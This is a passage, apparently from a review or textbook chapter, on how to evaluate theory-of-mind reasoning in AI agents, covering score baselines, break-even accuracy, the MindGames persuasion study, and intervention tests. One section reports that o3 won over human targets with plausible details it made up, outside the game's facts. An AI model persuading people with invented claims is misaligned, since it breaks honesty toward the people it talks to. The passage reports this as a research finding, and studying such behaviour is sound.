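*The Arcade Learning Environment* gives an early example of how an average can mislead. One learning method appeared far better than the others on average, entirely because of its score in a single game, Zaxxon.

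Later agents made the problem worse. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compares its agent with MuZero, which plans ahead, on 57 games. It reports both ordinary normalised scores and capped ones, which count anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0.

| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% |
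| Games above the human tester | 57 | 51 |

MuZero scored 27,469 per cent in Beam Rider, which alone added about 480 percentage points to its mean. In Venture it did no better than random play. The median doesn't reveal this failure because it depends only on the middle of the ranking. Capping the scores does reveal it, but a capped score can't distinguish an agent that just beats the tester from one that scores a hundred times as much. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also took Agent57's highest average during training as its final score, so its lead on the capped measure may be partly due to keeping the best of many tries.

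*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. A few huge scores can't dominate it, and unlike the median, it falls sharply if an agent scores zero in nearly half the games. The paper also recommends the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1.

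They showed how unreliable the older summaries were by training each of five agents 100 times on a set of 26 Atari games and drawing smaller samples from those runs. Most published results for these games came from three or five runs, but the median was quite uncertain even with 50. On ProcGen, many new methods that were reported to beat older ones had only a 50 to 70 per cent chance of doing so on a randomly chosen game. Many researchers have since changed how they report results. For example, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports the median, mean, interquartile mean and optimality gap, all with confidence intervals.

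Dropping the extremes can hide failures that users of a method would want to know about. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes DQN agents that occasionally got stuck in a corner of a simple grid and never learned to find the goal. An interquartile mean can leave out such failures. In the box game, taking the interquartile mean over the five trial types would drop the first agent's zero on the "swapped back" trials, the only result that identifies it as a rule follower.

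### When acting on beliefs pays

A different floor makes sense for an evaluator who has to decide whether to use an agent at all. Beaumaster and Schrater study a coordinator that acts on what it infers about its teammates. They put 0 at the score of a passive policy that ignores beliefs ("do nothing"), and 1 at the score of the same coordinator when it has true beliefs:

$$B = \frac{\text{score} - \text{do nothing}}{\text{informed} - \text{do nothing}}$$

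Because the ceiling uses the same coordinator, the gap measures how much the coordinator would gain from having true beliefs, not how far it is from the best possible play. A negative $B$ means that the team would do better if the coordinator ignored its own inferences.

From this scale, Beaumaster and Schrater derive how accurate the inferences must be. Suppose the coordinator holds one belief about each of $W$ teammates. Acting on a correct belief adds $1/W$ to $B$, and acting on a wrong one adds $\ell/W$, where $\ell$ is negative if the mistake is worse than doing nothing. If a share $a$ of the beliefs is correct, the expected result is

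$$B = a + (1-a)\,\ell$$

At the break-even accuracy $a^*$, the gains from correct beliefs equal the losses from wrong ones, so $a^* = (1-a^*)\,|\ell|$, which gives

$$a^* = \frac{|\ell|}{1+|\ell|}$$

If a wrong action loses as much as a right one gains ($\ell = -1$), the coordinator needs to be right more than 50 per cent of the time to score above zero. If a wrong action loses three times as much ($\ell = -3$), the break-even point is 75 per cent. A coordinator that is right 70 per cent of the time would then average 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, even though most of its beliefs are correct.

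They tested this in three simulated tasks, first by giving the coordinator false beliefs at a controlled rate. In one task, twelve workers follow hidden rules about which jobs they take, and do fairly well if left alone. The break-even accuracy rose from 65.5 to 77.9 per cent as the penalty for a bad assignment rose from a wasted round to losing the worker for several rounds. Another task was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Each player also had a hidden convention for reading hints. The break-even accuracy was 62.1 per cent when the team had five lives, and so could survive several mistakes, and 84.5 per cent when it had one.

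#### Where accuracy misleads

Beaumaster and Schrater applied to real systems the policy of deploying a system if its accuracy exceeds the break-even point. It led to deploying some systems that should have been rejected and rejecting others that should have been deployed.

It rejected useful systems in the worker task. Seven small trained classifiers were right about only 42 to 53 per cent of the workers, below the break-even point at every penalty. Yet acting on their output beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and penalty, by as much as 0.76. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of their errors were of the kind that led to a penalty, so their typical mistake was much cheaper than the formula's single value of $\ell$ assumes. (These classifiers learned from snapshots of a single round, so a high $B$ shows only that their output is useful, not that they reason about minds.)

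In Hanabi, the policy approved harmful systems. It accepted five language-model deployments that did worse than a team giving only hints that were safe under either convention, though two of the five were borderline. It also accepted two deployments of a Bayesian program that lost 0.23 on the normalised scale.

#### Errors that occur together

The Hanabi systems failed because their errors were correlated. Suppose two observers are each 80 per cent accurate, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the team loses a card only when both are wrong, it loses the card 4 per cent of the time with independent errors, but 20 per cent if the observers always make the same mistake. Shared errors therefore hurt a team whose members can cover for one another. If one wrong observer is enough to lose the card, the team loses it 36 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with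 shared ones, so sharing errors helps.

Hanabi teams depend mostly on members covering for one another's errors. In games with five lives and 70 per cent accuracy, teams with independent errors gained 0.26 over the belief-free team, while teams whose members shared every error lost 0.09.

Copies of a language model share many of their errors, and this overlap is not as much smaller in more accurate models as one might expect. Beaumaster and Schrater had three copies of each model infer a teammate's convention from the opening rounds.

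| Teammates who had received a hint | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three wrong, if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

Single errors fell by about two thirds, but failures of the whole trio fell by less than half.

A proposed alternative to accuracy is a test that simulates the loss from each wrong belief and each pair of wrong beliefs, then combines these losses with how often the system makes such errors together. Across 20 random splits of the language-model data, the test never approved a clearly harmful deployment, while the accuracy policy approved 3.2 per split. However, the test also rejected more deployments that would have helped, 9.3 per split compared with 7.5 for the accuracy policy.

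The study is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Beaumaster and Schrater registered 73 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 48 held, three held in part, 21 failed and one was not scored. They had predicted, for example, that shared errors would help in Hanabi games with one life, but the benefit and the harm cancelled out. The predictions about rising break-even points and copies failing together held, which makes the general pattern more credible than the theory's finer details. They had registered no prediction for the striking result they measured in the seven classifiers.

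### A reporting template

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by reporting the raw scores beside every reference, with intervals, for each type of trial. A full report would give all five trial types, but a shortened one for the two agents that scored 88 might look like this:

| Right answers | Ordinary trials (90) | "Swapped back" trials (10) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 88 | 0 | 88 |
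| 95% interval | 92–100% | 0–31% | 80–94% |
| Second agent | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| 95% interval | 78–93% | 69–100% | 80–94% |
| Random, five boxes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Random, two baited boxes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| "Always small" | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| The 90-point rule | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Ideal observer | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Average of ten people | 78.4 | 4.0 | 82.4 |

The last row assumes that the four people who tracked beliefs made all their slips on ordinary trials. The group's average should also be reported with its interval, which is about 16 points either way.

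An evaluator who adds a normalised score should name its floor and ceiling and include the uncertainty of both in the score's interval. When the test is a collection of games, publishing the result of every run, as Agarwal and colleagues did, also helps because readers can recalculate the score with a different floor or average.

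## A complete comparison: persuading a partner whose mind is hidden or revealed

MindGames, the persuasion test mentioned earlier, uses several of these reference points. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had people and language models try to persuade a partner to choose a particular policy, and compared both with a persuader that discloses facts at random. The persuader can see what the partner knows and wants in one condition, but has to find out by asking in the other.

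The test is meant to detect what Moore and colleagues call *planning theory of mind*, the ability to change what someone does by working out which of their beliefs to change. The Sally–Anne test requires only predicting what someone will do.

### Two facts to tell and two to withhold

Each game has three proposals, and each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things. These effects are the game's nine facts. In a scenario about AI policy, the three things are safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine facts and has eight messages to win the target over to one proposal. The target knows only five and has its own preferences.

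The target is a simple program that scores each proposal $p$ by adding up the effects it knows about:

$$V(p) = \sum_i k_{p,i}\, v_i\, u_{p,i}$$

Here $u_{p,i}$ is 1 if the proposal raises attribute $i$, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it does neither. The target's preference $v_i$ is 1 if it likes the attribute, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent, and $k_{p,i}$ is 1 if the target knows the proposal's effect on the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The target chooses the proposal with the highest score, and in a tie it keeps the one it preferred earlier. It believes what the persuader discloses and answers questions truthfully, but it volunteers nothing and ignores rhetoric. GPT-4o sorts the persuader's messages into disclosures and questions, and the program handles everything else.

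In an example adapted from the study, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target likes public trust, dislikes fast development and is indifferent to safety. The target knows that C raises public trust and that A doesn't affect it. It doesn't know four facts: A slows development, C speeds it up, B slows it down, and B raises public trust.

| What the persuader has disclosed | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Target's choice |
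|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because of the tie |
| A slows development and C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to disclose the facts about A and C, one for each, and withhold the two about B. Telling the target everything fails because a fully informed target would prefer B, and the persuader can't take a fact back. Moore and colleagues generated all their games with this structure, so praising only one's own proposal never works either.

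### The random persuader

With three proposals to choose from, a floor of 33 per cent might seem natural. But the target starts with one unwanted proposal and would end with another if it knew everything, so a persuader has to do something quite specific to win. Moore and colleagues instead imagine a persuader that draws $n$ of the nine facts at random, with repeats allowed. It wins if it draws both useful facts and neither harmful one:

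$$P_{\text{win}} = \frac{7^n - 2\cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

Of the $9^n$ equally likely sequences of draws, $7^n$ avoid both harmful facts. The formula subtracts the $6^n$ of these that miss one useful fact and the $6^n$ that miss the other, then adds back the $5^n$ that miss both, which it subtracted twice. The result peaks at 7.5 per cent with six draws. The persuader too often misses a useful fact with fewer draws and too often discloses a harmful one with more. Moore and colleagues used a stricter floor of 10 per cent for their statistical tests.

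Even 10 per cent may be slightly low. The formula counts a game as lost if the persuader discloses either harmful fact, but in the example, disclosing just one creates a tie between A and B, and the target stays with A if it has already moved there. Under that rule, a persuader that disclosed six random facts one at a time would win about 12 per cent of games like the example.

### What people and models scored

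Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people online, who played 202 games in the hidden condition and 199 in the revealed one. Participants earned a dollar for every win on top of their hourly pay. The language models played about 200 games per condition. The researchers studied o1-preview most closely, which OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering.

| Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
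|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | about 18% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model | similar to o1-preview | about 70% |
| GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models | similar to o1-preview | 20% or less |
| Random disclosure | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Moore and colleagues don't give o1-preview's exact score in the hidden condition, and the differences they report imply two different values. They say people scored 11 points higher than o1-preview, which implies 18 per cent, but also that o1-preview gained 68 points in the revealed condition, which implies 10. The higher figure is more likely, because they elsewhere give the score as about 20 per cent and their statistical test results fit 18 much better than 10.

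On that figure, o1-preview won about 36 of 200 games, whereas a floor of 10 per cent would give 20. If all the games were independent and equally hard, chance would produce that many wins less than once in a thousand times. But Moore and colleagues' test, which allows for differences between the game's five cover stories, gives a p-value of 0.133. Their result is compatible with either chance or a modest ability.

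### The gap between the two conditions

The revealed condition works like an informed oracle, with the advantage that the same model plays with and without the extra information. In this condition o1-preview scored 78 per cent, so it can usually plan what to disclose once it has the target's beliefs and preferences. The choice is not trivial, since the four missing facts can be disclosed in 16 possible combinations. GPT-4o and the Llama models did badly with the same information, so a model also needs the ability to plan.

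In the hidden condition, the persuader must also ask questions, infer the target's state from the answers, and decide when to stop. The inference is easy because the target says what it knows and likes. A persuader can ask about both in its first message and then have all the information shown in the revealed condition, with seven messages left. An ideal player would therefore win every game in either condition. The model scores about 60 points lower in the hidden condition, mostly because it fails to ask or discloses too much before it has the answers.

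The conversations support this reading. On average, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. Language models asked about everything the target knew and wanted in at most 23 per cent of games, compared with about 40 per cent for people. People also made use of the conversation. Their success rate rose from zero after one message to 20 per cent by the third and 29 per cent by the eighth, while the models did about as well after one message as after eight.

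### Did the model know that it could ask?

Perhaps o1-preview would have asked the target questions if it had realised that the target would answer them. The instructions warn that the other player may have any preferences and may lack information, but they don't mention that it answers questions. The target's stock reply does mention this, but the target gives that reply only to messages that neither disclose nor ask anything.

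Moore and colleagues tested the language models on four variations of the hidden condition, with 20 games each. One added a hint that the persuader might ask what the target knew and valued, and that the target would answer truthfully. Another replaced the target with an automated screening system and removed words such as "think" and "believe". They report clear gains for o1-preview only from the other two variations. It won 60 per cent of its games when the prompt included an example of a perfectly played game, and 80 per cent when it had to choose its moves from a fixed menu of questions and disclosures, about the same as in the revealed condition.

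The hint's failure is evidence against the idea that o1-preview only lacked permission to ask. When a menu listed asking as one of its moves, the model could ask, use the answers and plan. It played only 20 games in that format, so the 95 per cent interval for its score runs from 56 to 94 per cent, but even the lower end is far above its usual result. The model seems to have had the necessary skills but not to have used them unprompted.

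It is less clear whether this reflects a failure of theory of mind. Moore and colleagues argue that someone who understands other people well would know to ask, so a language model's failure to ask is evidence that it lacks this understanding. However, a language model trained mainly to answer questions might also fail to ask for missing information in a task that involves no other mind. A larger test of both people and language models, using the automated screening system, would help separate these explanations.

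Asking more often was also not enough to help the weaker models win. In some variations they asked about everything in up to 100 per cent of games but won no more often than before.

### Why seeing the answers did not help people

People did slightly worse when they could see the target's mind, winning 22 per cent of games instead of 29. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071), but one would expect a large improvement, because anyone who can discover the target's beliefs and use them to win should also be able to use those beliefs when they are shown on the screen.

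Participants asked about the target's knowledge and preferences roughly as often when the answers were already displayed as when they were hidden. The most likely explanation is that many participants didn't take in what was on the screen. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that people had trouble reading and understanding the instructions. They also consider a less charitable explanation, that people ask out of habit even when a simpler method would do.

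Some people never won, while others won all five of their games, so the average of 29 per cent describes few of the participants. The comparison between conditions is also less reliable because an error forced the researchers to rerun the revealed condition later. They tested the simplified versions of the game only on language models, so nobody knows how much a clearer format would have helped people. The human score of 22 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how well people can plan when they know another person's beliefs.

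### Simple rules that might also win

The study includes a random baseline but no baseline rule that ignores the partner's beliefs. In a follow-up study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that an agent that beats random disclosure may still be using a simple heuristic. At least two such heuristics are worth testing.

A persuader could disclose one new fact per message in random order, ask each time which proposal the target now prefers, and stop once it names the right one. This strategy wins whenever both useful facts come out before either harmful one, which happens in one game out of six, or 17 per cent, about the same as o1-preview's score.

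Alternatively, the persuader could ask which proposal the target prefers at the start, then disclose everything about that proposal and the persuader's own, and nothing about the third. In the example, this reveals exactly the two useful facts. This strategy would win every game in which both harmful facts concern the third proposal, though the papers don't report how many games are like that.

Neither rule requires the persuader to know what the target believes or values. People may have used a similar rule, because the measured rate at which they asked about everything fell markedly once the researchers excluded questions such as "What is your top choice?". Their 29 per cent result is good evidence that they did better than random disclosure, but weaker evidence that they planned around the target's beliefs. An evaluator could settle this by running both rules on all the games and using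 the better score as the minimum to beat.

### Replacing the program with people

The 2026 study tested o3, a stronger OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, in three experiments. In the first, o3 played about 200 games per condition against the same program. Moore and colleagues compared o3 with the people from the 2025 study.

The second experiment had 152 participants, some of whom acted as targets. These targets received preferences to act out and a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit them. The third experiment had 79 participants, and its targets used their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The persuader could therefore also win by changing what the target wanted. The number of games is in brackets.

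| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| Program | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| People acting out preferences | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People acting out preferences | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |

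Against the program, o3 repeated o1-preview's pattern in a more extreme form. It asked more than o1-preview had, but often after it had already disclosed too much. In one published conversation, o3's first message praised its proposal for raising development speed and public trust, and disclosed four facts in all. It didn't ask how the target felt about speed and trust until its fourth message, and the target disliked both.

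Moore and colleagues note other possible causes of o3's failure, including limits on multi-step planning and a poor fit between o3 and such an unhelpful partner. GPT-4o also made errors in sorting the messages. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater said contained a disclosure, so some facts may not have registered with the target. But o3 won 65 per cent of revealed games with the same sorting, so these errors can hardly explain most of the gap.

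With human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition. Its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions (p = 0.005 in the second experiment and 0.013 in the third). The abstract of an earlier version of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* claimed that language models outperformed people across all conditions, but the revised version does not.

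The samples are also small because the researchers discarded games in which the target's first choice didn't match its preferences, 182 from the second experiment and 224 from the third. The 94 per cent comes from only 18 games. When they put the discarded games back, o3's lead in the revealed conditions remained, and its lead in the hidden condition of the third experiment also became significant.

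### Why persuading people is weaker evidence

o3's success with human targets may not mean that it understands real people better than an artificial program. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a human target. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2 per cent of o3's games and 2 per cent of those with human persuaders. The actual success rates were 51 per cent for o3 and 34 per cent for human persuaders. Most wins must therefore have come from something other than disclosing the right facts and withholding the wrong ones.

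Part of the difference comes from ties, where the program keeps its earlier choice but a person may go along with a partner who seems to care more. In the second experiment, human targets made the same choice as the program in 61 per cent of games and an equally good one in another 20 per cent. In the remaining 19 per cent, the person's choice was better than the program's under the assigned preferences. The targets were seldom persuaded to choose something bad for them, since many games had an option that suited both players better than the target's first choice.

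People also volunteer information, which removes much of the need to ask. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 asked about only 0.4 items of the target's knowledge or preferences per game, compared with 4.7 against the program, but it could still use whatever its partner mentioned.

o3 could also win with arguments unrelated to the game's nine facts. In a conversation about ocean energy, it described slow turbines, artificial reefs and a 2 per cent royalty for local towns, none of which were in the scenario. The program would have ignored these details, but the human target was curious about them and eventually chose o3's proposal. A persuader can make such plausible claims without working out what its partner believes.

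Another problem is that Moore and colleagues kept 7.5 per cent as the floor for human targets, although they had calculated it for the program. A person who ignored the conversation and picked at random would choose the persuader's proposal a third of the time, and human persuaders in the second experiment won only 34 and 35 per cent of their games.

Some targets may well have chosen this way. The researchers discarded half of the completed games in that experiment because the target's first choice was wrong. If all those targets were guessing, about 91 others would have guessed right by luck, and their games would make up half of the 184 that remained. This is a worst case, since some of the targets in the discarded games probably made honest mistakes. A better floor would come from people who talked to a persuader that disclosed facts at random.

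These objections apply to human persuaders too, and they don't show that o3 ignored its partners' beliefs. It may have adapted its arguments to what people told it. But its success rate with human targets would be much the same if it had relied on general persuasiveness. The program is therefore still the better test of the intended reasoning, even though few real partners behave like it.

### Newer models

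Newer models have replaced both o1-preview and o3, and there appear to be no published MindGames scores for models released in 2026. The results therefore don't show what current models do in the hidden condition.

The nearest newer evidence comes from a different task. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can give another character a particular belief by moving objects and directing people, without talking the character into it. The study compared six language models with a group of people on 600 tasks. GPT-5, from August 2025, succeeded on about 80 per cent and was the only model to beat the people, though its performance was less robust than theirs when the context changed. This result makes it less likely that planning around beliefs is beyond language models in general, but it doesn't show whether a newer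 model would ask a MindGames target what it wants unprompted.

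## Changing what each agent knows to test the reasoning directly

Suppose an agent scores 97 in the illustrative box game and gets all ten "swapped back" trials right. It has beaten random choice, every listed rule and the average of the ten people, but it may still be following a rule that nobody listed.

An *intervention* can rule out many rules the evaluator hasn't listed. The evaluator changes one thing that the intended reasoning depends on, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the agent's choice changes as that reasoning predicts. If it does, the agent isn't following any rule that ignores what changed. Evaluators can change what the other agent knows, give the tested agent the correct beliefs, pair it with an unfamiliar partner, or alter its internal activity.

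### Changing only the other agent's knowledge

In the box game, the evaluator can run the same events twice, once in the opponent's view and once behind a barrier. The table shows what happens to the choices of a belief tracker and three rules when the opponent misses an event instead of seeing it.

| What the opponent misses | Belief tracking | Swap counting | "Ever blocked" rule | The 90-point rule |
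|---|---|---|---|---|
| One swap | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Two swaps, the later undoing the earlier | same | same | changes | changes |
| The placing of the small treat | same | same | changes | same |

An agent that changes its choice only in the first row is using information about what the opponent saw, not counting swaps or following another rule that ignores the opponent. The other rows are just as important because they detect rules that change the choice whenever a view is blocked. But an agent following the amended rule, with its exception for two missed swaps, would also pass all three rows. A positive result therefore shows that the choice depends on what the opponent saw, but it doesn't show that the agent represents what the opponent believes. The goggles test rules out more explanations because the other agent's visible behaviour is the same in both conditions.

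An agent that never changes its choice shows no sign of considering what the opponent knows. But it may not have noticed the barrier, so the evaluator should ask it separately whether the opponent saw the swap.

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind in a scheduling task. Five people tell one another what is in their calendars. Two of them then learn that an appointment they could have moved is now fixed. In the public version the whole group hears about the change, and in the private version only one go-between does. The true calendars are the same in both versions. For each person, the tested model has to schedule five meetings using only what that person knows, while disrupting existing appointments as little as possible.

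On the 29 tasks that all six models answered completely in both versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro always gave everyone an optimal plan. GPT-6.1 Sol no longer gave all five people an optimal plan on five of these tasks in the private version. It may have failed to track who knows what, but the extra work may also have contributed, because people with different information need different plans and the model has to solve several scheduling problems instead of one.

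The task also has a strong belief-blind rule, which is to give everyone the best plan for the true calendars. Yin and colleagues found that this rule would be right in 466 of 485 cases (96 per cent), compared with 69 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Only the other 19 cases distinguish the rule from tracking what each person knows. Gemini got all 19 right, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got ten each, and the two smallest models got none.

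### Changing something that should make no difference

Evaluators can also change something that the intended reasoning should ignore. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had language models negotiate in pairs over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each side had a private table of points that showed how much it cared about each issue. After 160 negotiations, the researchers froze the transcripts and asked a model to name one side's top priority from them.

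In one comparison, researchers gave an outside reader its own table of points and changed only that table, keeping the transcripts identical. The reader named the right issue 66.6 per cent of the time when its priorities matched those of the negotiator it was judging, and 51.6 per cent when they were opposed. It was evidently filling gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior had no effect.

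The rule "the other side wants what I want" ignores beliefs, yet it does well whenever the characters in a test have similar preferences. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for similar and opposed preferences.

They also asked each negotiator what its partner believed the negotiator's top priority was. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 per cent of the time, though that belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. A negotiator that always assumed its partner was right would have matched only 51.2 per cent of the time, so the negotiators must have predicted at least 44 per cent of their partners' mistakes.

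Li and colleagues do not treat the models' success at predicting a partner's mistaken belief as good evidence of theory of mind, although the Sally–Anne test also involves predicting one. Both sides can see the same conversation. If a negotiator has talked mostly about salary, its partner will probably conclude that it cares most about salary, and the negotiator can predict this from the same messages. Neither answer requires working out what is in the other side's private table, and the models were much less accurate when they had to do that. Taking part in the negotiation didn't help either, since outsiders who read the transcript named the top priority about as often as the participants did (53.8 and 51.2 per cent).

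Two features of the study weaken this conclusion. The same model answered all the questions for both sides, so when it predicted a partner's belief, it was largely predicting its own reading of the same text. Agreement would be unsurprising even when both answers were wrong. The study also compares the 51.2 per cent with uniform guessing, at 20 per cent, but not with an ideal observer. Some negotiators were allowed to misrepresent their priorities, so the transcripts may not have contained enough evidence for a much higher score.

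The agreements themselves are evidence that doesn't depend on the reader. In every negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue. They agreed on that outcome in 23.4 per cent of deals, compared with 24.8 per cent for deals drawn at random from those acceptable to both. But the negotiators did slightly better than random deals on total value, losing 20.5 per cent of what was available instead of 24.1 per cent.

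### Stating a belief and acting on it

An agent may describe another's beliefs correctly and then act as if it didn't know them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call predicting what others will do *literal theory of mind* and adapting to them *functional theory of mind*. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference the "knowing-doing gap".

Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by how far an agent's predictions are from its partner's actual moves. They measure functional theory of mind by *regret*, the reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with the best response to that particular partner:

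$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ is what the best response would have earned. In rock, paper, scissors, a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one. Against a partner that plays rock every time, the best response is paper. A player that chooses at random averages zero, so its regret averages one point per round.

The researchers had language models play 100 rounds against partners that always made the same move. They separately asked each model to predict its partner's next move, and calculated what the model would have lost had it played the best response to its own predictions. For comparison, they included a simple program that counts the partner's past moves.

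| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner almost perfectly but played no better than chance. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, played almost perfectly, but its separate predictions were poor. These results show that a model can be good at one task without being good at the other, though the models are too old for the figures to show how large the gap is today.

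In most tasks, an agent could act poorly because it plans poorly, not because it misunderstands its partner, but rock, paper, scissors requires hardly any planning. Riemer and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3 70B which move its partner was about to make. The model still lost 0.24 points per round, three times as much as the counting program, which had to learn the partner's habit from scratch. The researchers attribute much of this loss to the model's difficulty in reasoning over a long record of past rounds.

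This supports the objection, because Llama 3 had nothing left to infer about its partner, so its remaining losses can't be due to a failure to infer. High regret therefore shows that an agent adapts badly, but not why. Riemer and colleagues would accept that, because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves and don't require an agent to have an explicit model of its partner. Regret is the more useful measure for deciding whether to let an agent act on its own, but it has to be broken down further to show whether the agent reasons about beliefs.

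### Handing over the correct beliefs

Evaluators can separate an agent's ability to infer beliefs from its ability to use them by telling it the beliefs it would otherwise have to infer, as the revealed condition of MindGames does. In the box game, they could tell it which box the opponent thinks holds the large treat. If its score rises to the ceiling, it can use beliefs, and its earlier errors came from failing to infer them. If its score stays low, it has trouble with something else, such as planning, understanding who moves first, or using what it was told. A high score in this condition alone doesn't show that the agent would infer the beliefs itself.

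Yin and colleagues tested six models in a simulated house where people had to find objects and take them where they belonged. The people had seen different rooms and received different messages. The models could assign jobs, send messages and explore. The researchers compared the models' success on 40 tasks with and without a correct account of what each person believed. Separately, they gave the models the correct beliefs and asked 218 standalone questions about where a given person would fetch an object from.

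| Model | Single questions right, beliefs supplied (218) | Tasks completed unaided (40) | Tasks completed, beliefs supplied (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 218 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 216 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 218 | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 218 | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 218 | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 218 | 38 | 40 |

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model improved most, which suggests that missing or mistaken beliefs had caused many of its failures. The 4B model answered every question correctly but still completed only eight tasks, so its main difficulty was something other than its beliefs. The 9B model showed one such difficulty: in 35 of its 40 attempts with beliefs supplied, it kept exploring and never assigned anybody a job.

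Yin and colleagues ran each task once per condition and report no significance tests. The changes for the 4B model and Claude are small enough to be due to chance. Even if the 4B model gained three tasks and lost none, chance alone would move all three in the same direction one time in four. The 27B model's net gain of eight is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how many tasks it lost.

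Claude, Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol had little room to improve. Their high scores are weak evidence that they were using people's beliefs, because a hand-written script that explored first completed 39 of 43 tasks. A script that relied on what each person believed completed 42, and one that relied on the objects' true locations completed 13.

The study also compared models' choices with *belief tables*, in which the model lists where each person thinks each object is. Without help, the 4B model made 145 correct choices on the 218 single questions, but in all 145 cases its belief table for the same moment contained at least one error. Each choice may depend on just one of about 13 entries, so these errors don't show that the model was guessing. Still, a correct choice is poor evidence that a model has every belief right. Conversely, Gemini made 26 wrong choices at moments when its entire table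 was correct.

The scheduling task best supports the planning objection. In all 455 cases, Claude correctly worked out what each person believed the calendars to be, getting 80 entries right each time, but only 309 of its plans were optimal. On a smaller set of 335 plans, giving Claude the correct beliefs in symbolic form raised the number of optimal plans from 232 to 283. Some of its failed plans respected everything the person knew but moved more appointments than necessary, which is not a failure of theory of mind.

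### Pairing the agent with unfamiliar partners

An agent that has practised with one partner may have learned only what works with that partner, and nothing about what partners know or want. To test this, the evaluator can replace the partner with one that behaves differently, such as a box-game opponent that now prefers the small treat. An agent that predicts actions from the opponent's beliefs and goals should adjust within a few trials, while one that has memorised good responses to the old opponent will keep using them. The word-matching players in Decrypto failed a test of this kind when people replaced their usual partners.

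This is partly why Riemer and colleagues chose partners that always make the same move. Language models that play against each other tend to produce games like those in their training text, and a partner that plays rock 100 times in a row is unusual. Success with one kind of unfamiliar partner may not carry over to another. The DeepSeek model lost only 0.07 points per round to partners with a fixed move, but 0.91 to a partner that responded to its previous moves. The counting program lost 0.22 to the same partner.

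If an agent adapts to a new partner, it isn't relying on habits that work only with its old one. It may still not be reasoning about beliefs, since the counting program also adapts, and it only tallies moves. To rule out counting, the evaluator needs a new partner whose past moves don't predict its next move well unless the agent considers what the partner has seen. If an agent fails to adapt, it may have had too little evidence. An ideal observer can show how many rounds a player would need to learn the new partner's policy.

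### EnactToM: tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in 300 tasks set in a simulated house. Teams of mostly two or three agents have to put objects in the right places and open or close things. Each agent receives private facts, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet to use, but only its partner can reach it. In half the tasks, agents also have private goals.

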